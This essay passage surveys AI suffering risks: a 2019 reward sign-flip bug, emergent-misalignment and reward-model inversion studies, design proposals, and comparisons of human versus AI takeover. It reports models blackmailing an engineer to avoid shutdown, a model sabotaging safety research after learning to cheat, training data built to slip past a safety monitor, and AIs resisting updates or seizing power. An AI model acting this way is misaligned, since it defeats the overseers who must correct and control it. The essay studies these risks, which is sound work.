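Byrnes accepted that sign errors and threats from other AIs are dangers specific to an AI with the full range of human values. But he distinguished trying to build such an AI from safety research in general, which might end up recommending against building one. He compared researchers to a team that studies the rules of a new board game for an hour while its opponents watch television. He would bet on that team, even though it may come up with some bad strategies.

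St Jules doubted that anyone could keep the two kinds of research apart, since work on teaching values to AI can later contribute to a riskier project, whatever its authors recommend. They eventually agreed that their main disagreement was over how much safety research helps on some reasonable views and does no harm on any. Byrnes thought most of it did, and gave the example of studying what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit. St Jules thought very little did, because he saw comparable risks on both sides of most projects.

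Lukas Gloor, who helped revise the definition of s-risks, argues that progress in alignment raises the chance of complete success but also shifts the likely failures from goals far from human values to near misses. This argument is compatible with both positions. AI companies would try to align their systems even if every researcher motivated by long-term risks stopped, so near misses would remain possible. Gloor therefore recommends working directly to prevent the worst failures, which even people who expect alignment to fail can do by trying to influence how it fails.

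### The sign error of 2019

A small version of SignFlip has already happened. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI researchers trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human labelers compared possible continuations, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices and gave each continuation a score r. The language model was supposed to maximize

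r − β × KL

where KL measures how far its writing has moved from the original model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away. Without this penalty, the model finds strings of nonsense that happen to score well.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug, introduced when a programmer reorganized the code, that reversed the reward. This would usually have led to incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model in effect maximized −r − β × KL. It was therefore trained to produce the continuations people would like least while still writing natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the starting passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested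 letting any labeler halt training, as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line.

Two details match Tomasik's example. The training still worked competently, and the researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The labelers' instructions also contributed to the harm, because the model would not have settled on sexual content if nobody had told the labelers to mark it down. Because of this incident, the forum post *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* reconsiders the view that outcomes worse than death are extremely unlikely.

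But this bug occurred in a system that nobody was watching overnight, and it was obvious and easy to fix once someone read the output. To cause an s-risk, a similar bug would have to escape every test or arise after the last one, in an AI already powerful enough to take control and prevent people from correcting it. The incident is evidence that simple bugs can reverse a goal without destroying competence, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen at the end of a carefully supervised project.

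### Models that turn malicious

The values of modern AI systems, if they have any, are spread over billions of numbers, so there is no function V in the code for a stray minus sign to reverse. The most relevant evidence about whether those values can still flip comes from emergent misalignment, in which a little training on one kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model further on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

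*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) produced the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning. The researchers found patterns of activity inside the models that correspond to "misaligned personas", and one toxic persona controlled the behavior most strongly. A few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to restore alignment. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans compared such a pattern to a knob that can increase or decrease evil, and said that some models had written about needing to adopt a "bad boy persona". Such a pattern may be the closest equivalent in a neural network to the minus sign in SignFlip.

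Training a model to write insecure code can also make it behave badly in other ways. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that a model can learn only the narrow behavior it is trained on, but this takes an extra penalty to keep the rest of its behavior unchanged. Without the penalty, becoming generally bad fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance. A model trained on millions of human stories has already learned something about what bad characters are like, and acting like one explains every training example.

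The clearest case of inverted preferences involves reward models like the one OpenAI used in 2019. Developers use reward models' scores to train other models, so a faulty reward model can pass on its faults. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two leading reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. Each pair had a sound answer and a harmful one, and they labeled the harmful one as better. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, sport and home repairs.

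| Reward model based on Llama | Prefers harmful advice, eight fields | Prefers harmful answer, broad questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0% | 0.5% |
| After training to prefer politer medical advice | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| After training on harmful medical advice | 87.6% | 16.9% |
| After training on harmful financial advice | 97.6% | 36.9% |

These models chose the harmful answer in roughly nine cases out of ten or more. A model that had become indifferent to harm would choose it about half the time, so their preferences had inverted. They also remained competent, losing only about five points on a standard test of reward models. The inversion was much weaker on the broad questions in the right-hand column. When asked what the AI would do as ruler of the world, the model with medical training preferred the harmful answer only 1% of the time and the one with financial training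 18%.

Puri and Prakash also examined how the flip happens. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and scores it mainly by how closely the arrow points in one particular direction. Before the extra training, the arrows for sound and harmful answers were 27.6° apart. Afterward they were 3.5° apart, and the harmful answers pointed slightly closer to the rewarded direction. Training on politeness narrowed the gap almost as much, to 4°, but the sound answers mostly stayed ahead. Ordinary narrow training can therefore bring sound and harmful answers so close together that a shift of a few degrees would reverse their ranking.

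Language models were more resistant than reward models. With the same harmful pairs, one based on Llama went from favoring the harmful answer in 25% of cases to between 54% and 71%, and one based on Qwen never reached half. When the language models wrote their own answers to the broad questions, at most 8% were misaligned, and one training method produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. Some of the measured cases may not be a change of character. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* gives the example of a model trained on fiction that answered ordinary questions in the style of a story, and an automated judge marked those answers as misaligned.

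In most of these experiments, researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, but developers could also introduce it by accident. Evans described an Anthropic model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. Screening can miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that passed a safety monitor but still made a small research model misaligned.

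This evidence makes pure indifference look less like the natural result of training going wrong, because the models used what they knew about human values to behave badly. However, the personas are closer to film villains than to −V. A villain may want money, power or revenge, and most would not spend a galaxy's resources on producing the greatest possible suffering. An AI with such a character and no rivals could still cause agential suffering on an enormous scale, so it would belong in the neighborhood of SignFlip that worries Tomasik. The experiments examine what models write and prefer now, and none measures how likely such an AI is to take control.

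None of this is evidence about MisconfiguredMinds. A wrong theory of what makes a mind happy is enough to cause that failure, even without malice, and experiments on chatbots' behavior can't test whether the theory an AI would rely on is right.

### Whether good values carry over

If bad behavior spreads this easily, good behavior might too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI working on its own can achieve its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model did something wrong 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about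 1%.

Training on these dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, so it could make a model look safe on the test without making it much safer elsewhere. Another dataset, in which the user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, matched the best results on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text and also improved the audit results. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

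These results suggest how a near miss could go unnoticed. Developers train the model on the situations they can think of, and it behaves well in those. Its values could still be wrong in situations far from any they have tested, such as running a galaxy. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story was not called Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct was tied to a particular character and did not extend to everything the model might do.

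Later findings are mixed. Anthropic has also described AI agents that developed fixes for ten alignment failures, and the best fix still worked in longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model against emergent misalignment caused by learning to cheat. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Such training makes models better on average, but it cannot yet guarantee that they will keep their values in untested circumstances. Outside its training, a model may fall back on habits learned from human text, which could be good, bad or irrelevant, so poor generalization doesn't imply that its values will be inverted.

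### Staying away from the worst goal

One proposed remedy is to design AI so that no small error could turn it into something like SignFlip. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than the AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. It argues that an AI's design should be very different from any design that would lead to such an outcome. An AI that maximizes a complete description of human values fails this requirement, because one misplaced minus sign would make it pursue the worst possible outcome.

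A decoy meant to protect against a sign flip could be lost when the AI builds its successor. The designers add a term W to the AI's goal, so that it maximizes V + W, where W makes some harmless object count as the worst thing in the world. Arbital's example is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If the sign flips, the AI fills the universe with these pieces of paper instead of suffering. But before any flip, an intelligent AI would notice that nobody would make such papers if W did not exist. The easiest way to prevent them is to leave W out of its successor, which removes the protection. A better decoy would be something that happens occasionally anyway, weighted only enough that the AI makes a small effort to prevent it.

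Arbital prefers the more radical solution of never giving an AI a complete description of human values, at least for the first powerful AIs. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, people would label both death and fates worse than death "bad", without telling it which was worse. If its goal were reversed, the AI might still kill everyone, but it would lack the information to pick out anything worse.

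This does not make the AI safe in general. Any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its restraints failed, just as a small change could make a calculator that produces 34 produce −34 instead. According to Arbital, when bad outcomes are very common among possible designs, designers can only try to prevent the errors that lead to them. Designs that lead to fates worse than death are much rarer, so designers can stay far away from them, and doing so is worthwhile even if the probability of such fates is already tiny.

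The drawback is that early AIs could not have the general aim of learning what people value, because anything that identifies the best futures also identifies the worst. Such an AI could not help people decide what a good future would look like. One reader of the Arbital page pointed out that it would have no preference between human extinction and something worse, and would not help a dying patient who was begging for an end to the pain. Another reader doubted that the separation is possible, since learning that someone values being free of pain means comparing it with being in pain.

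Current language models make the proposal harder to carry out. They have already read about torture, hell and other horrors, so a developer can no longer keep this knowledge from them. Separation would have to apply to what a model wants rather than what it knows, and the experiments on personas suggest that a little training can make a model want some of the things it previously only knew about. The proposal also conflicts with the most successful alignment methods. Kutasov and colleagues got the best results by teaching Claude the reasons behind good behavior and giving it a rich description of its character, whereas Arbital's principle is to leave an AI's picture of human values incomplete. A developer who followed the principle would have less protection against ordinary misbehavior but more against an outcome that is probably far rarer and would be far worse.

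## AI that faithfully serves a society with today's values

Suppose that developers avoid both near misses and sign errors, and build a powerful AI that does what a broad public wants, whether that public is the voters of a large democracy or of the whole world. The amount of suffering in the future then depends on what those people want and what they will tolerate to get it. Most people dislike cruelty but also eat meat from factory farms, and an AI that served them faithfully would help produce that meat as readily as it would help cure diseases.

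In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (July 2026), Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran treat aligning AI with society's present values as a danger in its own right. They argue that it could preserve and amplify society's moral blind spots, perhaps permanently. Their examples include larger factory farms, more suffering among wild animals, digital minds that suffer as a by-product, and copies of lives that contain severe, chronic suffering. They give no probabilities for these outcomes.

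The best reason for a separate category is that better alignment doesn't solve the problem. It makes paperclip maximizers and near misses less likely, but an AI that follows people's wishes more exactly will also carry out their bad wishes more exactly. The outcome depends heavily on which wishes it follows. People's purchases suggest they want cheap chicken, but many also say they want farm animals to be treated well, and they might want something else again after a day in a slaughterhouse. Companies mostly train current models to do what the user asks, which is closer to serving people as customers than to working out what they would want on reflection.

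Leighton and Veldran class AI as aligned with flawed values only if it is also beyond human control. If a company still controls the AI that makes its farms more efficient, they class the result as human misuse. The animals suffer equally in both cases, but people who can still give the AI new instructions can end a cruel practice when they change their minds.

### Factory farming, slavery and torture

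Factory farming is the main evidence that people who don't want anyone to suffer can still cause suffering on a huge scale. In 1970 people killed roughly 10 billion land animals for food, fewer than three per person. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, puts the number slaughtered in factory farms in 2025 at over 70 billion, or more than eight per person. The human population little more than doubled in that time, so population growth explains less than half of the increase. People also ate more meat and switched toward chicken, and it takes well over a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one cow.

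By contrast, slavery and judicial torture have lost official support. European courts once routinely tortured suspects to gather evidence. Prussia abolished the practice in 1754, and most of Europe followed within about a century. In 1888, Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, and Mauritania abolished it in 1981. Neither evil has disappeared. The International Labour Organization estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labor in 2021, and some police forces still torture people in secret. But hardly any government now defends either in public.

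These successes are good evidence about how a future society would treat its human members, but much weaker evidence about how it would treat animals or digital minds. Enslaved people revolted, escaped and published accounts of their lives. Forethought points out that many groups won better treatment by campaigning for themselves, which chickens can't do. Digital minds might be able to speak, but their developers could design them never to complain.

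Forethought also doubts that past moral progress shows a lasting tendency. Many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain, and values today might be far more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may also have spread because societies that held them did better economically, in which case the trend could stop once human labor has no economic value.

It is also hard to predict the future from factory farming. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think it more likely than not that animal farming will shrink substantially or stop, because meat substitutes will probably become cheaper to produce and moral concern is spreading to animals. They acknowledge that meat consumption per person has been growing for over fifty years. But animal farming would have to grow by several orders of magnitude to count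 as an s-risk, and Earth has little room for that. No one would farm animals in other star systems if machines could make the same meat more cheaply.

The example better supports the more general prediction that people will accept severe suffering when it is useful to them and the victims can't object. An article from 80,000 Hours makes a similar inference from history as a whole. Since atrocities have been so common, and past societies didn't recognize their own, it would be suspicious if atrocities had ended thirty years ago. Recent atrocities have also taken place alongside great wealth. This is a reason to expect serious moral mistakes in the future, but it doesn't indicate how many victims they will have.

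### Wildlife on other planets

Wild animals already far outnumber farmed ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are about 10,000 vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. Many small species have huge numbers of young, most of which die early. If a pair of fish produces a million eggs over its lifetime and the population stays the same size, on average only two survive to replace their parents. Many eggs die before they can feel anything, so counting deaths overstates the suffering, but others hatch and live long enough to starve or be eaten.

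A society might spread wildlife to other planets for reasons that many people find attractive. Insects and plants could help make a planet habitable, and people who love nature might think forests and animals would improve a barren world. Horta and Rozas warn in *Animals and Longtermism* (2024) that indifference to animals' interests could help expand wild animal suffering. The nature lovers would not be indifferent to animals in the ordinary sense, but they might care more about species and landscapes than about how each animal's life went.

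DiGiovanni, who wrote a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's article in 2021, uses a simple calculation to show how much this could matter. Suppose there is one chance in a million that humans will spread wildlife, or simulations of it, on the scale of a million Earth-sized planets. The expected amount is then

10^-6 × 10^6 = 1

so a very unlikely project adds as much wildlife in expectation as the whole Earth has now. The probability is only an assumption, and a sceptic could choose one a thousand times lower. Biological wildlife would be a slow and wasteful use of a planet for a civilization that could live in computers, and DiGiovanni considers simulated wildlife the likelier form.

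Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a mathematical model of a future in which people much like us settle space and take animals with them. They assume there will be fewer animals per human than now. The total value is positive if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A human with 85 billion neurons counts as much as 85,000 insects with a million neurons each under the first rule, but only about 290 under the second. Nobody knows which rule is better, or whether either is right, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz say changing their other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result. Even a positive total would not rule out an s-risk, because the humans' happiness would not cancel the animals' suffering.

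### Games, stories and copied lives

An indifferent AI would run simulations only to answer questions, but people might also want simulated worlds for their own sake, as games, historical dramas or virtual nature reserves. Brauner and Grosse-Holz include minds simulated for entertainment among the sentient "tools" that future people might create. Many players want characters who behave convincingly, though few want them to really suffer. If a very accurate imitation of a frightened person is itself frightened, as Arbital's argument about detailed models suggests, more realistic games could produce suffering that no player intended.

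The number of suffering minds could easily become large. If ten billion people each had a private world with a thousand conscious characters, there would be ten trillion characters. If one in a hundred led a life of severe misery, there would be 100 billion miserable lives at once, about as many as all the humans ever born. At the published estimate of 10^25 minds per star, all these worlds together would use about a trillionth of one star's capacity, so no one would have to notice them because of their energy use or cost.

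However, a game designer could easily avoid creating characters that suffer. A single AI could play the characters while knowing that they are fictional, as an actor knows that a dagger is a prop. Whether that AI would itself suffer is uncertain, but a society that worried about the problem could at least look for designs of this kind.

A society could also create suffering by copying lives that it considers good. Surveys suggest that most people are fairly content, and a public that values human life might want vastly more of it. If it created 10^15 digital people who resembled the present population, and one in a thousand had a life dominated by severe depression or pain, there would be a trillion terrible lives in a mostly happy civilization. People who can design minds would probably remove severe depression from themselves and their children, but some might refuse to change human nature,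 or respect for autonomy might stop anyone from interfering in communities where life was bad.

### The case for optimism

The strongest reason for optimism is that people rarely want suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare what future people will want for others with what we would want after careful reflection. The two might be parallel (future people value what we would value), orthogonal (they value things we would be neutral about) or anti-parallel (they value exactly what we would consider bad). There are far more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposite, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that most of what people now want for others is kind. They therefore expect future people to spend much more on creating happiness than on creating suffering.

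They also think this deliberate spending could matter more than accidental joy or suffering. Per unit of energy, a mind designed to feel intense joy would feel far more than a digital worker whose joy or misery is a side effect of its job. Evolution may have made animals' pain stronger than their pleasure, but a designer wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. Even if most people didn't care how digital workers felt, a little concern could be enough to make the workers' lives good.

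Wealth should make such concern easier to act on. Someone who is already rich gains little from another luxury, but rescuing a second animal does as much good as rescuing the first. Forethought accepts that this should raise the share of resources spent on others but doubts that the share would become a majority. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some people might also want more for themselves without limit, such as more galaxies to own or shrines to themselves in each one.

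Forethought asks whether people would use most of the universe well, which is a much harder test than avoiding an s-risk. If painless digital workers cost 1% more to run than painful ones, a society that gave away 6% of its income could easily afford them. A minority could even pay the difference for everyone, and a majority that didn't care how its workers felt would have no reason to refuse. Forethought calls this moral trade and gives the example of paying a shop to discount alternatives to animal products. This is a strong argument against expecting incidental suffering, though people known to pay to prevent suffering might also attract threats.

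Finally, a society in charge of its AI might learn through better science which animals and programs feel pain, and AI could do much of that research. Sotala and Gloor discuss suffering risks that a superintelligence could prevent as well as those it could cause. A public that came to care about wild animals could use AI to help them, on Earth or elsewhere, whereas in a world without people they would remain exposed to predators and disease.

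DiGiovanni accepts that technology will probably end the worst of factory farming, since vegan food could become the easier choice, but argues from history that this may not be enough. Anyone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would prevent a large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, even though much moral progress followed. People could repeat the mistake with digital minds, which are stranger to us than animals are. Helping wild animals would also take a large coordinated effort, which many environmentalists would oppose.

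The disagreement is partly about how much more future people will spend on aims we would endorse than on opposite ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume 40 times as much in a rough estimate of whether humanity would relieve more suffering in space than it caused. DiGiovanni thinks 10 times is the most anyone should assume, because people who mean well may increase suffering by spreading life, and this change alone reverses the estimate's conclusion. Both ratios allow for a lot of suffering, since about 2.4% of this spending goes to the opposite aims at 40 to 1 and about 9% at 10 to 1. These are guesses about an average over possible futures, so most futures could have almost no such spending while a few have a great deal. Someone can therefore expect more good than bad overall and still think the s-risk is substantial.

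One can also be pessimistic about moral progress without expecting much suffering. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) describes the present world as a moral catastrophe, partly because the harms of animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. But its main concern is that the future will fall far short of how good it could be. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the series, would give suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. He still suspects that working toward very good futures is generally a higher priority than working on s-risks, because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create something bad. A future in which trillions of digital workers were mildly content but could have been ecstatic might be a catastrophe in Forethought's sense, but it would not be an s-risk.

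### Would people recognize digital suffering?

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in early 2025, counting only systems capable of subjective experience as digital minds. The median expert gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle, 20% that someone will have created one by 2030, and 65% that someone will have done so by 2100. Caviola called the estimates a bit surprising in an interview for PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds*, which also mentions a 73% probability that digital minds will ever be created.

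The experts disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall. None of the survey's headline figures is the probability of an s-risk, since a digital mind could be perfectly happy. People who choose to study digital minds may also be more inclined than others to think them possible. Still, the survey makes it hard to dismiss the issue as one for the distant future. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns that people could end up using more AI systems than animals, and that their use of AI could grow faster than their use of animals did.

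The public expresses more concern for AI than the history of chicken farming might suggest. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found surprisingly high moral concern for AI in a nationally representative survey of 3,500 people. According to a review by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, 71.1% of respondents in a 2023 survey thought people should treat sentient AI with respect, and 57.4% supported developing welfare standards for it. In an earlier survey, only about a third leaned toward giving sentient AI the legal status of a person. The questions about respect and welfare standards assumed that the AI was sentient. In practice, people would have to decide whether it was sentient while relying on it for cheap labor.

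*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) compares four futures, which differ in whether AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. The paper ranks them by judgment, without assigning probabilities. It ranks as worst the future where AI is conscious but society believes it isn't. The second worst is the one where AI isn't conscious but society believes it is, because people could then sacrifice real interests, including their own control, for machines that feel nothing.

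People in the AI industry are far from agreeing on which mistake to fear. In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that developers should avoid making AI seem like a person because there was "zero evidence" that AI is conscious. The philosopher Robert Long challenged that claim (*Digital Minds in 2025*, 2025). Anthropic later said it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, although it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status (*Can AI 'feel' pain?*, Business Standard, October 2026). Suleyman then called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" and argued that models will be very hard to control if their training teaches them that their welfare matters (*Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings...*, TechSpot, December 2026).

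Others worry about too much sympathy for AI. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. None of these people speaks for the public, but their disagreement is some evidence against a future of simple neglect, because they are already arguing seriously about digital minds before anyone knows whether any are being harmed. The disagreement also shows that people can oppose AI welfare for reasons other than greed. A careful society might decide to ignore signs of suffering because it thought responding to them would weaken its control over AI.

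### Keeping the power to change course

Even if people recognize their moral mistakes, an aligned AI could prevent them from correcting them. An AI whose goal is to satisfy the wishes people had in 2030 would keep doing so after they changed their minds, and might resist attempts to update it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends avoiding this problem by giving the AI the goal of satisfying whatever people want at the time, since the ancient Greeks might have given a powerful AI many values that people now find unethical. It suggests that the AI could imitate a parliament representing different moral views, and that people should revise its goals as they discover moral mistakes, without letting those goals drift by accident.

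This would remove the most direct route to lock-in, but people would still have to want to change. Forethought compares superintelligent AI advisers to the advisers politicians choose now, who mostly share their employer's outlook and explain how to put it into practice. Someone who enjoys a game full of conscious characters may never ask whether the characters mind. The parliament would help only if somebody in it represented those characters. Stewart and Ronen Bar found that intergovernmental frameworks for AI systematically exclude animals' interests (Stewart, *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*). Animals are rarely mentioned, and then usually as resources or parts of an ecosystem.

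Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that later generations could call off the settlement of space for moral reasons only if they had good values, good information and enough coordination to stop everyone else. People like that would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway, so the chance to reconsider is worth least in the futures where it is most needed. When they modeled a future whose value was 90% likely to lie between −0.9 and 0.9 on an arbitrary scale, the option to decide later added only 0.07.

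Leighton and Veldran would therefore make preventing suffering a priority in AI development and governance now, while people still have control. Writing that priority directly into an AI's goals would risk a SignFlip, but governments can also regulate farms, games and digital labor without changing any AI's goals. The most urgent decisions may concern space. *Better Futures* argues that the first settlers could gain permanent control of almost all the resources anyone will ever reach, perhaps within years or decades of an AI-driven industrial boom. If they took today's attitudes to animals and digital minds with them, a later change in attitudes on Earth would help only if the settlements still accepted instructions from Earth.

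## AI that obeys one ruler or a small group

A society that controls its AI jointly will usually include people who object to cruelty, and they can argue, vote or pay for painless alternatives. If one person or a small group takes over the world with an aligned AI, nobody else's objections count unless the new rulers want them to. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans toward thinking this would be worse than takeover by a misaligned AI. He compares how good or bad the whole future would be, so his conclusion may not apply to suffering.

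### How a few people could take over

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse. A coup by a group of Soviet leaders in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. An AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle if it obeyed the plotters. A president could use it openly, or a few people at an AI company could secretly train the company's models to be loyal to them.

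*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on ideologies such as Nazism and totalitarian communism, adds that AI might make coups possible through manipulation and with little bloodshed, which could tempt people who would never lead an armed uprising. It describes the danger as especially acute in the United States, where a few companies have the most advanced AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo worries more about concentrated power than about a third world war, mass unemployment or misuse of AI by weak actors. He thinks one to three companies could take over all the jobs while choosing their AI's values in secret.

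The new ruler might also be someone who stole the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter imagined a company that refuses to use its most dangerous model but fails to protect the model's files. A thief would have to be able and willing to break into a large company or the US government, which suggests they would misuse the model.

None of these sources estimates the probability of such a takeover. The fanaticism essay cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus of a 74% chance that transformative AI leads to a multipolar outcome. The remaining 26% covers every kind of singleton, including misaligned AIs and AIs that serve a whole society. However, a multipolar period could still end with one ruler.

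The chance of a human takeover also affects the chance of an AI takeover. A ruler who defeated all rivals could end the race to build stronger AI and spend more time on safety. But the prospect of ruling the world would make people race harder, and a misaligned AI might help an ambitious human seize power and then get rid of that person.

A world ruler would probably be harder to remove than any past dictator. Stalin and Mao stayed in power until they died, and foreign armies overthrew Hitler and the Khmer Rouge. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and the AI could watch for rebellion. It might also keep the ruler alive indefinitely, through medicine or by copying their mind onto a computer.

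### Why a misaligned AI might be kinder

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI. He argues that current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people because of how they are trained. Evolution favored selfishness and cruelty in humans when these traits were advantageous, and people still often benefit from behaving badly because nobody can watch them all the time or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behavior. They may sometimes reward bad behavior by mistake, but no human is rewarded nearly as much for being kind.

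People who seize power are probably worse than average. Davidson expects many of them to have "dark triad" traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain). Some might hurt people out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with alien goals would have no reason to do. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, for example in responding to threats. But a ruler who took the AI's advice could do just as well.

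Several commenters on LessWrong doubted that current models are really nice. One described Claude as a fictional character that the underlying AI plays because of its instructions and training. Another replied that an AI that plays the same role in every relevant situation has become that role. But ruling the world is very different from any situation in training, and alignment training often generalizes poorly. A further objection was that a capable enough AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behavior is rewarded, so its behavior would be very weak evidence of what those goals are.

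Davidson himself raises two related problems. If an AI has seized power, its developers evidently failed to make it accept human control, so they may also have failed to give it good values. He also expects future models to learn mostly from automated tasks such as writing software, with a smaller share of their training devoted to kindness. These tasks reward steady progress and efficient use of resources, and an AI with such drives might use much of the future for things nobody values.

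Evan Hubinger replied that Davidson would be right if developers stuck to training on text with a little human feedback. He expected them to train models much more by rewarding results, which would probably make alignment much harder. Developers have since moved toward this kind of training. Hubinger argued that harder alignment makes an AI takeover more likely and makes the AI's values worse if it does take over.

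There is also a reason to be more hopeful about human rulers. Dictators often hurt people to gain or keep power. A ruler has less reason to do so if they already rule the world, can have almost anything they want and have an AI that can prevent any rebellion. This reason for hope doesn't apply if the ruler enjoys cruelty or believes the victims deserve to suffer.

### The average ruler is not the average person

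Davidson uses a graph to show how AIs could be better than humans on average while the AIs that seize power are worse than the humans who do. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose we score the quality of everyone's values, and human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. AIs have a mean of 1 because they are kinder on average, but a spread of 3 because their values are much harder to predict. Everyone who scores below −1 seizes power, and nobody else does.

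For a group with mean m and spread s, let z = (−1 − m) / s. The average score of those who seize power is then

m − s × φ(z) / Φ(z)

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve to the left of z. This gives

Humans: 0 − 1 × 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ −1.5

AIs: 1 − 3 × 0.319 / 0.252 ≈ −2.8

The AIs that seize power are therefore worse on average, even though AIs as a whole are better. The wide spread also produces far more extreme cases. About 19% of the AIs that seize power score below −4, compared with 0.02% of the humans.

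Davidson thinks that a cutoff based on values is not quite right. An AI with excellent goals might seize power to achieve them, while one with bad goals might leave people in charge because it respects laws and property. A takeover mainly shows that the AI lacked this respect, which is only moderate evidence that its goals are bad. On the human side, he suspects that selection could be very strong. Changing the example to reflect either point reverses the result:

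| Who seizes power | Average human score | Average AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone below −1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |
| Humans below −3, AIs below −1 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Humans below −1, and a quarter of AIs, chosen by a trait only partly related to their values | −1.5 | −0.9 |

In the last row, the trait has a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of the AI's values. In this example, an AI takeover is better than a human one whenever that correlation is below about two-thirds. Nobody knows the real correlation, or even how to put human and AI values on the same scale, so the example can't show which takeover would be worse. It does show that the good behavior of today's average model isn't enough to answer that question.

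### An empty universe or a cruel one

Even if the scores were known, they would not measure the risk of astronomical suffering. A universe of paperclips with nobody in it would score terribly because it wastes every chance of happiness, but it would contain no suffering. A future in which a ruler gave billions of people good lives and tortured a few million enemies forever might score better.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 human rulers would create a pleasant world and five would build vast prisons for digital minds. Suppose also that 99 of every 100 misaligned AIs would leave the universe empty and one would build the same kind of prisons. Most people would prefer a human ruler, even though the risk of astronomical suffering would be five times as high as with a misaligned AI.

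An indifferent AI could also cause suffering through its workers and simulations, and models trained on human writing can adopt malicious characters, so humans would not be the only source of cruelty. One LessWrong commenter noted that an AI that developers only just fail to align is more likely to keep some human values. That makes the future look better overall, but it could increase the risk of suffering because the AI might be a near miss.

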